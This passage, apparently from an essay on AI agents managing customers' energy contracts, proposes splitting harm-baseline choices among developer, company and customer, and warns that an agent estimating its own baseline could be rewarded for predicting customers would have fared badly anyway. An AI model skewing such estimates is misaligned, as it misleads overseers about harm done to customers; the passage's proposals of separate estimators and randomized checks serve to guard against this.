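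The cases above suggest dividing the choice among the developer, the company and the customer, though again this recommendation doesn't come from the cited work. The developer would set a minimum baseline that the company couldn't lower. Here that minimum would be leaving the contract alone, so the switch is a harm of $50 whatever the company prefers. The company could add stricter baselines. If it advertised the cheapest plan, it would owe the customer that plan, and the harm would be $150. Customers could relax the baseline for themselves but not for anyone else. For example, Alice could let her assistant gamble with her own $80 but not with her brother's savings.

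People who never use the system can't change its settings, so they depend entirely on the developer's minimum. An outside body should approve that minimum, because developers have interests of their own, as their exceptions for rivals' releases show. The minimum also has to include a safe fallback for any agent that can't safely do nothing, such as one driving a car. It will sometimes inconvenience customers, since an agent that finds a greener plan for $20 more would have to ask before switching, even if most customers would have agreed.

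The agent shouldn't estimate its own baseline. If training penalises it for the harm it predicts, training rewards it for treating customers better, but also for predicting that they would have fared badly anyway. A separate system should make the estimate and log it before the agent acts. Overman and Bayati's weaker evaluators already separate these jobs to some extent.

For energy contracts, the company can also test the inaction baseline directly by leaving a random one in twenty contracts alone and recording what those customers pay. If the estimated average cost of an untouched contract is $1,300 and the real average is $1,200, the estimates understate harm by an average of $100 per customer. The test gives only an average, so it can't settle a dispute about one person's bill, and customers in the sample miss any savings the agent would have found.
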